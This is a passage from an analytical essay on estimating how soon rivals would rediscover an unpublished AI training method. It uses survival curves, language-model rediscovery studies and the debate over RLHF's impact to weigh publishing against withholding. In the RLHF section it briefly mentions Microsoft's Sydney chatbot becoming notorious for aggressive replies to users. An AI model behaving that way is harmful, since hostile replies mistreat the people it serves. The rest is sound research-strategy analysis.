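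Newer models can do much of this without special training, especially if they can read records of past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,653 real experiments on training and running AI models, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each of a set of unseen changes would help, and the paper compares its ranking with the measured one. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean a ranking no better than chance. The correlation averaged 0.51 when the model had only a description and 0.77 when it could also read earlier results from the same setting.

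Records from other settings helped too, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five kinds of language model training. In a comparison of 13 models on one of the settings, the weakest model with records ranked the changes better than the strongest model without them. This suggests a rival with a large private archive of experiments has an advantage that outsiders can't see from its papers or staff list.

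None of these studies tested predictions of when someone would find an idea, so there is no comparable track record for judging a date from a language model. They do suggest a narrower use, in which the team describes its method alongside 15 other plausible changes, without any results, and asks a model to rank them. If the method ranks near the top, a rival using a similar model to choose experiments would probably try it early, once someone there had proposed it. The team can keep the method private by running the model on its own computers.

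### Asking a model to find the method

A more direct test is to give a language model the problem and see whether it finds the method. This only works if the answer wasn't in the model's training data. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a model trained on English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, like the helicopter or the photocopier, but don't report a result.

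If nothing about an unpublished method has leaked, no public model has been trained on it, so the team can test whether a current model rediscovers it. Older models are useful for checking the test itself. The team can take a method published in 2025, give the problem it solves to a model whose training data end in 2024, and see how often the model finds the method.

Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, gave seven leading models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that a paper cited, and asked each model for five ideas about what the paper might propose. Other language models judged whether the ideas matched what the paper proposed. Across 643 papers in six fields, 3.4 to 15.0 percent of a single model's ideas matched, depending on the model and field. In machine learning, the range was 3.4 to 8.2 percent.

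Those figures are for individual ideas. When three other leading models judged the matches, the model that did best in machine learning had at least one match among its five ideas for 39 percent of the papers. That would be a high success rate for a rival who could run five experiments. But a paper's references are a strong hint, because its authors chose them after they had the idea. A rival has to guess which 40 papers matter out of thousands. Chen, Fei and colleagues also haven't yet checked the matches against human judgement, and a lenient judge would inflate all the scores.

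A language model's success in proposing the method is much stronger evidence about whether rivals could easily find it than the model's failure. Suppose the team thinks there is an even chance that the method is within easy reach of rivals. It expects a model to propose the method in 40 percent of cases where the method is within easy reach and in 5 percent of cases where it is hard to reach. The chance that the method is within easy reach then rises from 50 to 89 percent if the model succeeds, but falls only to 39 percent if it fails. Even after a failure, a rival might find the method by running experiments, trying many more times, using a better model or employing someone with a good idea.

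If a language model lists the method among a thousand proposals, a rival would still have to work out which one was worth testing. The team should therefore record how many proposals the model made and how highly it ranked the method. It should also decide what counts as a match before reading any of the proposals.

Hints in the prompt can make a language model appear to rediscover a method that it would not have found unaided. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three small models to suppress what they knew about 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, and then gave them problems that needed the missing algorithm. Without hints, there were nine algorithms that none of the models recovered. One model's average success rate was 30.1 percent without hints, 38.8 percent with a general hint about the approach and 72.5 percent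 with a step-by-step explanation. With the explanation, it recovered every algorithm at least once.

A team member who knows the answer can easily hint at it in the prompt without noticing, for example by mentioning the one quantity that turns out to matter. It is better for someone who doesn't know the method to write the prompt from a short description of the problem. Public papers are fair to include, since rivals can read them too, but if the inventors choose which papers to include, their selection gives away part of the solution.

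Contamination, where the model's training data includes the answer, can be just as misleading. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a model had to pick which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence, in cases such as Einstein's account of relativistic mass against Lorentz's theory of the aether. It was right 87 percent of the time when the problem used the real names and 48 percent when the names were disguised. It seems to have remembered the history rather than worked out the answer.

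*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that later knowledge can affect a current model's answers even when the model is told to forget what happened after a certain date, especially if that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Training a model on old text works better, but later information can still leak in. Levine and colleagues' model knew about the New Deal and some details of the Second World War, despite its 1930 cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by testing models on 2,344 dated events from before and after their cutoffs. A team using a 2024 model to test a 2025 method could do the same with a few dozen later AI papers.

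The team's own method is most likely to have leaked through a talk, a forum comment, or internal code that ended up in the training data of the company's own model. Using another developer's model avoids the last of these leaks, provided the team can run it privately. If that model proposed the training saving within its first few ideas, the team would have good reason to make its estimate much earlier than the experts' dates. If the model failed to propose the control technique, the team would have little reason to change its estimate.

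## Combining the evidence in a worked example

Suppose the team in the running example has kept its method private for six months and must now decide whether to publish it. It has looked up past cases, watched for signs of rediscovery and asked an expert. The calculation uses assumed values for every input, follows the training saving, and counts harm only from the first rival to use that saving.

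| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Past cases | Two rediscoveries in 12 months of secrecy |
| Time held so far | 6 months, with no visible rediscovery |
| Share of rediscoveries the team would see | Half |
| Useful window | 24 months from today |
| Absorption lag with paper and code | 2 months |
| Extra lag without code | 2 months |
| Control technique | Nobody else finds it within the window |
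| Private sharing | Recipients account for half the safety benefit, with a 20% chance of an immediate leak to the rival |

### From past cases to a survival curve

Suppose the team found four earlier training savings that their discoverers had kept private for three months each. In those 12 months, other groups found an equivalent twice. The obvious estimate of the rediscovery rate is 2/12, or 0.167 a month, but two events could easily come from a much higher or lower rate. A gamma distribution represents this uncertainty by giving each possible rate r a probability density proportional to

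r^(a−1) e^(−br)

The shape, a, is the number of rediscoveries, and b is the number of months of observation, which sets the time scale of the waits. With a = 2 and b = 12, the rediscovery rate has a 95 percent chance of being between 0.02 and 0.46 a month.

Averaging the constant-rate curve e^(−rt) over this distribution gives the survival curve

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a = (12/(12 + t))²

The curve falls to one half after 5 months, which is the median wait. The mean wait is longer, at b/(a − 1), or 12 months, because the rate may be very low. Within a 24-month window, a rival would lack the saving for 8 months on average, the area under the curve from 0 to 24.

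*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses the same curve to forecast earthquakes. Chile had large earthquakes in 2010, 2014 and 2015, and about seven years had passed since the last. Sevilla and Erdil measure time from the first earthquake, so they leave it out of the count. That leaves two in 12 years, which gives a 38 percent chance, or (12/19.5)², that Chile would have no more large earthquakes in the next seven and a half years.

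They recommend this approach over Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). The rule requires a number of trials, but time has no natural division into trials. After a decade without an earthquake, the rule gives a 67 percent chance of another quiet decade when counting in decades, but 52 percent when counting in years. The gamma curve gives the same answer in any unit.

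Sevilla and Erdil advise adding one imaginary event to the count when someone fixes the observation period in advance, as the team did. Without it, the formula would give zero probability to an event that has never happened. For the training saving, this raises the shape to 3 and cuts the expected wait within the window from 8 months to 5.3. They warn that the adjustment is a poor guide when data are scarce and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Both are true of the control technique, so the team should not use it there. The team can also leave it out for the saving, which has two real rediscoveries, but the size of the difference shows that an estimate from two cases is very uncertain.

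### Six months of silence

If the team would certainly have seen any rediscovery, six months without one add to the observation time. The shape stays at 2 and b rises from 12 to 18, so the expected wait within the next 24 months rises from 8 months to 10.3. *The Bus Stop Problems* (Distler, 2013) derives the same result for someone at an unfamiliar stop who doesn't know how often the buses run: "The longer we wait, the longer we expect to continue having to wait!" The wait is evidence that buses are rare, though it doesn't itself make the bus less likely to come.

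However, AI companies can find a training saving and say nothing. Suppose several rivals are searching, they go on making rediscoveries at the same combined rate, and the team would see half of them. In 100 situations like this one:

- in 44, no rival finds the saving within six months, since (12/18)² is 0.44;
- in 36, at least one rival finds it and the team sees this;
- in the other 20, at least one rival finds it but the team sees nothing.

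The second figure comes from halving the rate. Visible rediscoveries over six months are as frequent as all rediscoveries over three months, so the chance of seeing none is (12/15)², or 64 percent. Out of 100 cases, the team would see no rediscovery in 64, and a rival would have the method in 20 of those. Since the team has seen none, the chance that a rival already has the method is 20/64, or 31 percent.

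If a rival already has the method, the remaining wait is zero. If none does, which has a probability of 0.69, the expected wait is the 10.3 months calculated earlier. The overall expected wait is therefore 0.69 × 10.3, or 7.1 months, which is less than the team's initial estimate of 8 months.

Silence can therefore lengthen or shorten the estimated wait. It is some evidence that the rate is low, which lengthens the estimate, but a rival could also have found the saving unnoticed during those six months, which shortens it. With these inputs, the estimate lengthens only if the team would see more than about 65 percent of rediscoveries. If the team would see none, the silence is no evidence about the rate, and the expected wait falls to 4.6 months only because time has passed.

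The estimate also depends on the number of rivals. When several are searching, each rediscovery gives the team another chance to notice. A single rival can find the saving only once, so the chance that the rival already has it rises to 38 percent, and the expected wait falls to 6.3 months.

Distler's result also assumes a constant, though possibly unknown, rate. If AI agents are raising the rate, the lack of a rival publication so far is less reassuring for the team.

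### Publishing now or in six months

The rival would need time to absorb the paper. The assumed two months cover testing the saving on a larger model and building it into a real training run, for a rival that has the code. Applying the acceleration formula to the updated curve gives

0.69 × 18² × (1/20 − 1/42) = 5.9 months

The 20 is the 18 months of observation plus the two-month lag, and the 42 is the same 18 months plus the 24-month window. If the team waits another six months to publish, the rival can't use the paper until month eight, so the 20 becomes 26 and the expected acceleration falls to 3.3 months.

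The 3.3 months is an average over two outcomes. There is a 31 percent chance (the match with the earlier 31 percent is a coincidence) that a rediscovery will become visible during the delay, in which case publishing would no longer accelerate the first rival. If none becomes visible, publishing at that point would accelerate the first rival by 4.7 months. By then the team would know more than it does today and could reconsider instead of publishing automatically.

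Waiting six months avoids 2.6 months of acceleration but delays the safety benefit by six months. Whether to wait depends on the harm ratio, which is the harm from a month of the rival's cheaper training divided by the good from a month of better control across other developers. The two options are equal at a ratio of 6/2.6, or about 2.3. Publishing now is better below that ratio, and waiting is better above it.

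People disagree widely about this ratio. One writer quoted in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years from now, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so. Another commenter liked Anthropic's work on Transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably been pretty harmful. Neither gave a ratio, but the first would probably put it well below 2.3 and the second well above.

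### Releasing part of the method

If the team publishes the paper but withholds the code, the rival has to write its own. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) has the best data on how long this takes. Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code, and succeeded with 162. He could work out the dates for 90 of these. The median time was 53.5 days, but a few papers took years, which raised the mean to 218.8 days.

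The median suggests about two extra months, for a total lag of four months. This is weak evidence because one person did all the work, with breaks, and the median excludes the 93 failures. A company with a team of engineers would be faster, as Meta's estimated two-week delay with GPT-3 suggests.

AI agents may shorten the lag further. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents a paper with one results figure removed and asked them to reproduce the figure, at a smaller scale if necessary, in 60 minutes on a seventh of a high-end chip. Faraday, a small model trained to direct GPT-5.5 as a coding tool, scored higher than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 working alone. The papers were well known and the agents had internet access, so a new method would be harder to reproduce. Even so, a rival might learn within a day whether a published saving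 looks real.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 conference papers and found that exact reproduction is still difficult for them. The best agent in each category reproduced the main result of 41 percent of papers with released code, data and trained weights, 27 percent of those without weights, and 15 percent of those without code. For a training method, the relevant drop is from 27 to 15 percent, because the rival would train its own model anyway. But each category contained different papers, so some of the drop may be due to differences between the papers rather than the missing code. The study also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so a leading company's agents would probably do better.

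With a four-month lag, publishing the paper without the code gives an acceleration of 4.9 months instead of 5.9. If the missing code delays a strong rival by only two weeks, the acceleration is 5.6 months. Developers who want the control technique also need the code, and many of them have fewer engineers than the rival. Withholding it could easily delay them by two months and the rival by two weeks.

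The remaining option is to share the method with selected developers. The assumed 20 percent chance of a leak is a guess, because such arrangements have little track record between organisations. When a reader of the interpretability post asked how restricted sharing would work outside a single organisation, the commenter who had proposed it said he mostly meant keeping work within one research group, because he had no better ideas. He also imagined a preprint server where authors choose their readers, backed by legal agreements not to use the work for capabilities.

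The table compares the options. In the safety column, full publication now is worth 22 months, which is the 24-month window minus the lag, and the selected developers are credited with half of the benefit. The last three columns show the safety benefit minus the harm at different harm ratios, in units of one month of better control everywhere.

| Option | Acceleration | Safety benefit | Net, ratio 1 | Net, ratio 3 | Net, ratio 5 |
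|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish paper and code now | 5.9 | 22 | 16.1 | 4.3 | −7.5 |
| Publish paper without code now | 4.9 | 20 | 15.1 | 5.4 | −4.4 |
| Publish everything in 6 months | 3.3 | 16 | 12.7 | 6.1 | −0.5 |
| Share now, publish in 6 months | 3.8 | 19 | 15.2 | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Share now, never publish | 1.2 | 11 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Tell nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full publication is best at harm ratios below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.0, sharing the method now and publishing in six months is best. Sharing without publishing is best from 3.0 to 9.3, and telling nobody is best above that. Publishing the paper without code is never the best option with these inputs, because it delays the safety benefit by twice as much as it reduces the acceleration.

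Private sharing scores well partly because the assumed recipients account for so much of the safety benefit. If they accounted for only a fifth of it, sharing now and publishing in six months would score 5.8 at a ratio of 3, slightly less than simply waiting.

### Adding a group count and an expert forecast

The team's count of six nearby groups gave a rate of 0.125 a month, which implies a median wait of 5.5 months and an expected wait of 7.6 months over a 24-month window. The past cases gave a median of 5 months and an expected wait of 8 months before adjusting for the silence, so the two methods agree well.

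This agreement is a reason to trust the curve a little more, but not to treat the count as new data. The same groups probably made the rediscoveries in the past cases, and the team may have used the same old papers to guess how often a new method would be equivalent to its own. If the count only repeats what the past cases showed, adding it would enter those cases twice, raising the shape to 4 and b to 24. The average rate would not change, but the chance that rivals go the full 24 months without the saving would fall from 11 to 6 percent.

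The count is more useful when it differs from the other evidence. If it had given a rate of 0.02 a month, the expected wait within the window would have been 19 months. The team would then need to find out why the estimates differed. The four earlier savings may have been unusually easy to find, or the list of groups may have left out a large company.

The team can include an expert's forecast in its estimate by averaging survival curves. Suppose an expert who knows about the silent six months thinks that no rival has the saving today and gives a median of 12 months until the first one does. If the rate of rediscovery is constant, this forecast implies an acceleration of 11.1 months from publishing now. Acceleration is an area under the survival curve, so averaging the expert's curve and the team's with equal weights also averages their accelerations, giving a combined estimate of 8.5 months.

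Averaging is fairly safe when the expert and the team share some evidence because, unlike multiplying the two sets of probabilities together, it doesn't make the result more certain just because the two sources agree. But a forecast that rests mainly on the team's own past cases adds almost nothing and should get little weight. It helps to ask for the forecast before showing the expert any of the team's numbers.

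The expert has already taken the silence into account, so the team should update only its own curve before averaging, to avoid counting the silence twice. If the expert had given the same forecast six months ago, the team would have to update both. The chance of seeing nothing for six months would be 84 percent under the expert's slower rate and 64 percent under the team's curve, so the expert's weight would rise from 50 to 57 percent, and the combined acceleration would be 7.8 months.

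### Which assumption moves the result most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, with only the past cases and the silence as evidence. The last column shows how much acceleration the team would avoid by waiting six months.

| Change | Acceleration from publishing now | Avoided by waiting 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Past rediscoveries twice as fast (b = 6) | 3.5 | 1.7 |
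| Past rediscoveries half as fast (b = 24) | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| Average rate as in stable Chromium (b = 60) | 14.3 | 4.7 |
| Team would see no rediscoveries | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Team would see every rediscovery | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| 12-month window | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 48-month window | 7.8 | 2.6 |

The prior affects the result most. Halving or doubling b moves the acceleration between 3.5 and 9.3 months, a wider range than going from no visibility to full visibility produces. Using software flaws as the reference class raises it to 14.3 months. The amount of past evidence also matters. If the team had seen one rediscovery in six months instead of two in twelve, the average rate would be the same, but the acceleration would be 8.5 months, because having only one case makes a very low rate more plausible.

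The absorption lag matters less. AI agents could at most reduce it to zero, in which case publishing now would bring the rival's use forward by 7.1 months.

The window affects the total acceleration but not the choice between publishing now and in six months. A six-month delay removes only the months between the two dates on which the rival could first use the paper, and these fall well inside even a 12-month window. A team making only this choice can look for more past cases instead of refining the window. The window does matter if the team is considering never publishing.

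Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty, because several inputs can be wrong at once. The acceleration is 1.1 months with b at 6, no visibility and a 12-month window, but 16.6 months with b at 24, full visibility and a 48-month window.

The decision is less sensitive to the estimate of rediscovery time than it appears from these numbers. Waiting six months becomes better than publishing now at a harm ratio between 1.3 and 3.6, depending on the row of the table. In every row, a team that puts the ratio at 1 should prefer to publish now, and one that puts it at 5 should prefer to wait. Only a team whose ratio falls between 1.3 and 3.6 needs a better estimate of rediscovery time, and it would gain the most from checking whether its four past cases resemble its current method.

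## How reliable the estimates are

A team that publishes its method never learns how long a rival would have taken to find it on its own. Suppose the team in the running example forecasts a median wait of five months, publishes today, and sees a rival announce the same training saving in month seven. The rival has probably read the paper, so the date is evidence about the absorption lag, not about the accuracy of the forecast.

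A team can test its forecast only while the method is unpublished, and teams don't withhold methods at random. They have more reason to publish when they expect rivals to catch up soon, so withheld methods mostly test forecasts of long waits. Teams can also test short forecasts on methods they later publish, because every method stays private for a few months while the team writes it up. For example, a team can estimate the chance that another group will post an equivalent before the paper is ready, then check whether one did. But doing this well over four months is only weak evidence that the team can forecast four years ahead.

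Without such records, people argue from memory. The best-documented argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements train the model.

### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he made what he called a wild guess that his work there on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is 4.4 days.

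Christiano thought RLHF had so far added little commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to become more important, but also thought it would become more certain that others would have developed it anyway. On this view, the harm per month starts low, and the survival curve has fallen by the time the harm rises.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of it to RLHF. He also doubted that others would have done the RLHF work. He wrote that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up an RLHF pipeline in the 1.5 years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff came from OpenAI. The gap was about 30 months, from May 2020 to November 2022, which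 strengthens his point.

Part of the disagreement over the $10 billion was about definitions. Habryka counted all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano replied that he would probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent under that definition. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building powerful AI and that ChatGPT might have set off a race.

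Those estimates are for the release of ChatGPT. An estimate for RLHF also requires the share of ChatGPT's effect that came from RLHF and the time another laboratory would have needed to supply it. Most of the argument was about the share. Christiano thought a model trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He attributed ChatGPT's effect to the chat format, easy access, and the public's surprise at how far language models had come. Habryka called this the likely crux of the disagreement.

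The evidence on how RLHF compared with its alternatives was thin. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 to imitate the outputs that reviewers rated highest, and a later version with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement in the RLHF version, while users in the thread disagreed about how large it was. Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for its aggressive replies. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as another writer guessed, the alternatives might not be good enough to sell. One reply was that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

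The comparison between the two versions of GPT-3.5 also depends on what counts as an equivalent method. One commenter considered imitating highly rated outputs a type of reinforcement learning, which would make the earlier version RLHF in a broad sense. Others found this usage confusing. A rival has much less to discover under the broad definition than under one that requires a separate model to predict people's ratings.

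### What the RLHF case shows about rediscovery

Neither Christiano nor Habryka gave a date by which someone else would have built an RLHF pipeline. Christiano was sure it would have happened eventually. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have dropped the idea if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka would have found RLHF teams at organisations without ties to Christiano more convincing than the example of Schulman.

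*Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) lists DeepMind's Sparrow alongside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and DeepMind described Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for training language models with human feedback, had moved to DeepMind by then. Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager, told Fortune (2023) that Anthropic grew out of a group at OpenAI that had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The three laboratories therefore provide much less evidence than three independent discoveries would.

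Even data from three unconnected laboratories would not have given a rediscovery time, because the method was already public. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a post written soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT in early 2022, calls the model the culmination of public papers from 2017, 2019 and 2021. The 30 months are better evidence of how slowly laboratories take up a published method when they doubt its value. If unconnected laboratories had been adopting RLHF at a rate of 0.1 a month, the chance of seeing no adoptions in that time would have been only 5 percent. Meta then used RLHF in Llama 2, which it released less than eight months after ChatGPT.

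RLHF may also have sped up AI in a way that no estimate of its rediscovery time would capture. In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei said the whole reason for scaling up language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If so, part of RLHF's effect on AI progress came from the larger models people built to use it. Christiano likewise thought the strongest case for harm was that safety-minded researchers had helped train language models at all, rather than anything they did with RLHF.

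Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters" and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. Habryka similarly complained that people defended work on RLHF by saying both that others wouldn't do it and that others would do it anyway.

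Both defences can be right if the benefits start before the harm. Suppose another laboratory would have found RLHF after 36 months, and RLHF had no commercial value for the first 30. Publishing it would give safety researchers 36 extra months with the method, but give rivals only six extra months of profitable use. Christiano's account fits this pattern, since he says OpenAI did the work before it was a big deal commercially. The team in the running example can't make the same argument, because rivals would value cheaper training from the first day.

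### Adding up causes

Christiano also objected to how Habryka assigned credit. Investment in AI depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of the Transformer and much else. Christiano argued that if each of these got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the variation in investment they were supposed to explain.

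When several causes are each necessary for a result, their separate effects can add up to more than the whole. One commenter gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started the company without the other. Each founder's individual effect is the company's full value, so together their effects add up to twice that value. With ten necessary founders, the total would be ten times the company's value.

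The same thing happens with delays. Suppose a chatbot needs a training method, a large model and a simple interface. If only one were missing, other people would take 12 months to supply the method, 18 to supply the model or 3 to supply the interface. These three accelerations add up to 33 months. But if all three were missing and other people worked on them at the same time, the chatbot would be only 18 months late.

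The Shapley value is one way to make the shares add up. It averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the three could have been added, and divides the 18 months into 11.5 for the model, 5.5 for the method and 1 for the interface. A team deciding whether to publish the method should instead use 12 months if the model and interface will exist anyway, because that is the difference its decision makes. The Shapley split may still be a fair way to share credit.

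The sum of the separate effects can also be smaller than the combined effect. In the earlier example of five groups that might publish the same method, the individual estimates added up to 11 months, but if all five had held back, they would have gained 20 months.

Christiano later conceded that the variances of independent factors add up, rather than their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent factors could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka's figure is within that limit. Christiano's argument is still a useful check on large claims, such as crediting one method with half of a field's growth. If dozens of other contributions deserve as much credit, most of them probably had substitutes that would have arrived soon.

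### Which way the errors go

Authors usually want to publish, which gives them a reason to believe that rivals are close. They will therefore tend to underestimate both the rediscovery time and the acceleration. A company that wants to protect a cost advantage has the opposite incentive and may exaggerate how long its secret would last. Neither side of the RLHF dispute was neutral, since Christiano was judging his own work and Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed obstacles to commercial use. A team can reduce this bias by writing down its forecast before it discusses publication, or by asking someone who gains nothing either way to make the forecast.

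Hindsight also makes estimates too short. Christiano recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. By 2023 he was sure that others would have done it anyway. He could be right about both, because models improved so much in between, but someone who entered the field in 2023 would find the earlier doubts hard to imagine.

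Records written before the outcome are more trustworthy. Months before ChatGPT, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* predicted that RLHF would be a big deal. It argued that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested, because InstructGPT performed as well as a model with about 100 times as many parameters. This is fairly good evidence that someone outside OpenAI could see RLHF's commercial value without being shown ChatGPT.

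Inventors can misjudge their own progress too. Christiano's schedule for applying RLHF to language models was about 2.5 times too optimistic. He also expected some more ambitious safety methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than those the methods turned out to need. Someone who underestimates how hard their own project is will probably do the same for rivals' projects, which again makes the estimate too short.

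Estimates can also be too short because one developer's entry draws in others. After ChatGPT, Google and Microsoft put much more effort into similar products. Many rivals might have waited years without that demonstration, so anyone who estimated rediscovery time from the rush could wrongly conclude that they had been close all along. Such an estimate can also miss a further harm, because some of the new entrants might never have become rivals otherwise. Habryka worried about the larger number of companies as well as the lost weeks.

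For a team that wants to publish, all four errors make publication look safer than it is. Other errors make it look less safe than it is. For example, experts tend to underestimate AI progress, and the team cannot see what rivals keep secret. There is no reason to expect the two groups of errors to cancel out, and there is not enough evidence for a standard correction, such as doubling every estimate.

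### A record of withheld methods

The best remedy would be a track record of forecasts about withheld methods. A company could build one in five steps:

1. Write a dated description of the method and of what would count as an equivalent, then seal it.
2. Record the probability that a rival will have publicly described an equivalent after 6, 12, 24 and 60 months, assuming the company says nothing.
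3. Log anything that might give rivals a hint, such as a talk, a price cut or a departing employee.
4. When a rival publishes something similar, ask a judge who hasn't seen the forecast to compare it with the sealed description.
5. Score the forecast, including the methods that nobody has found.

The company can prove the date without revealing the method by posting a cryptographic hash of the document, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a word. The document should include a long random string, since otherwise an outsider could guess likely descriptions and check each one against the fingerprint.

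The forecast has to be about public descriptions of the method because the company can't see secret rediscoveries. When a rival publishes, the company can ask the rival's researchers when they first had a working version, which would help it estimate how long rivals keep such methods secret.

Leaving out the methods that nobody found would badly distort the score. Suppose a company withholds ten methods and forecasts a rediscovery rate of 0.1 a month for each, or an average wait of 10 months. Rivals find four of them, after 3, 5, 8 and 12 months, and the company stops watching the other six after 18 months. The four rediscoveries took 7 months on average, so the forecast looks slightly too long if the company counts only those. But the time watched across all ten methods adds up to 136 months. Four rediscoveries in that time is a rate of 0.029 a month, or an average wait of 34 months, which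 is more than three times the forecast.

To compare forecasters, the company can score each one on every method and add up the scores, with a higher total being better. If a rival finds the method at time t, the score is ln f(t), where f(t) is the probability density the forecast gave to that time. If nobody has found it by time c, when the company stops watching, the score is ln S(c), where S(c) is the probability the forecast gave to nobody finding it by then. On these ten methods, a forecaster who gave a constant rate of 0.1 a month scores −22.8, and one who gave 0.03 scores −18.1.

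This scoring assumes that the company's decision to stop waiting and publish doesn't depend on how close rivals are. If it publishes whenever it hears that a rival is close, it removes the methods that were about to be rediscovered, and the record will make rediscovery look slower than it is. Fixing the publication dates in advance would be better, as would choosing a few methods at random and withholding them for a set period. Random selection would also avoid the bias that arises because companies mostly withhold the methods they expect to stay secret.

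Such a record needn't be very large to reveal a serious error. Suppose a company seals 20 methods and gives each an even chance of rediscovery during the trial. If the forecasts are right and the discoveries are independent, rivals will find five or fewer only 2 percent of the time. If the true rates are a third of the forecast rates, they will find five or fewer 78 percent of the time. With only five methods, zero rediscoveries would be just enough to cast doubt on the forecasts, and a threefold error would produce that result only 31 percent of the time. Few companies have 20 suitable secrets, but several could pool their scores through a third party without disclosing any methods.

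No AI developer appears to have published a record like this. The RAND study of secret software exploits comes closest, because it followed a private stock of discoveries for 14 years, but nobody had forecast how long each would last. GCHQ's dated internal papers on public-key cryptography have the same limitation. A company could start quickly by reviewing methods it has used privately since, say, 2023 and checking which ones others have published. Employees who don't know the outcomes could then make forecasts as if they were at the earlier date, though they would struggle to ignore what the field has learned since.

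### Decisions that survive a threefold error

Until such records exist, a team should check whether its decision would change if its estimated rediscovery rate were three times too high or too low. An error that large is plausible. The example team's two past rediscoveries gave a 95 percent interval of 0.02 to 0.46 a month, and the upper end is more than twenty times the lower.

The table repeats the calculation from the worked example with the rate from past cases divided or multiplied by three. This changes the median wait from 5 months to 15 or 1.7 months, respectively. The other inputs, including the six months of silence, stay the same. The last four columns give the harm ratios at which each option is best.

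| True rate | Acceleration from publishing now | Publish everything now | Share now, publish in 6 months | Share now, never publish | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the estimate | 11.5 months | Below 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 4.8 | Above 4.8 |
| As estimated | 5.9 months | Below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.0 | 3.0 to 9.3 | Above 9.3 |
| Three times the estimate | 2.6 months | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 7.8 | 7.8 to 20.8 | Above 20.8 |

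If the harm ratio is below 0.9, publishing everything now is the best choice at all three rates. Between 0.9 and 2.8, the error can change whether the team should publish today or only share the method privately. Between 2.8 and 4.8, sharing it privately today is best at all three rates. The choice of rate affects only whether to publish in six months, which the team can decide then. Between 4.8 and 20.8, the error can change whether the team should share the method at all. Above 20.8, telling nobody is best at all three rates.

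Overestimating the rediscovery rate can lead to a larger loss than underestimating it. At a harm ratio of 2, the best choice under the original estimate is to share now and publish in six months. If the true rate is three times higher, the team would have done better to publish at once, but it loses only 0.8 units on the worked example's scale. If the true rate is three times lower, the team should never have published, and it loses 3.8 units. A team with a harm ratio near 2 that can't tell which error is more likely should therefore lean towards the longer rediscovery time.
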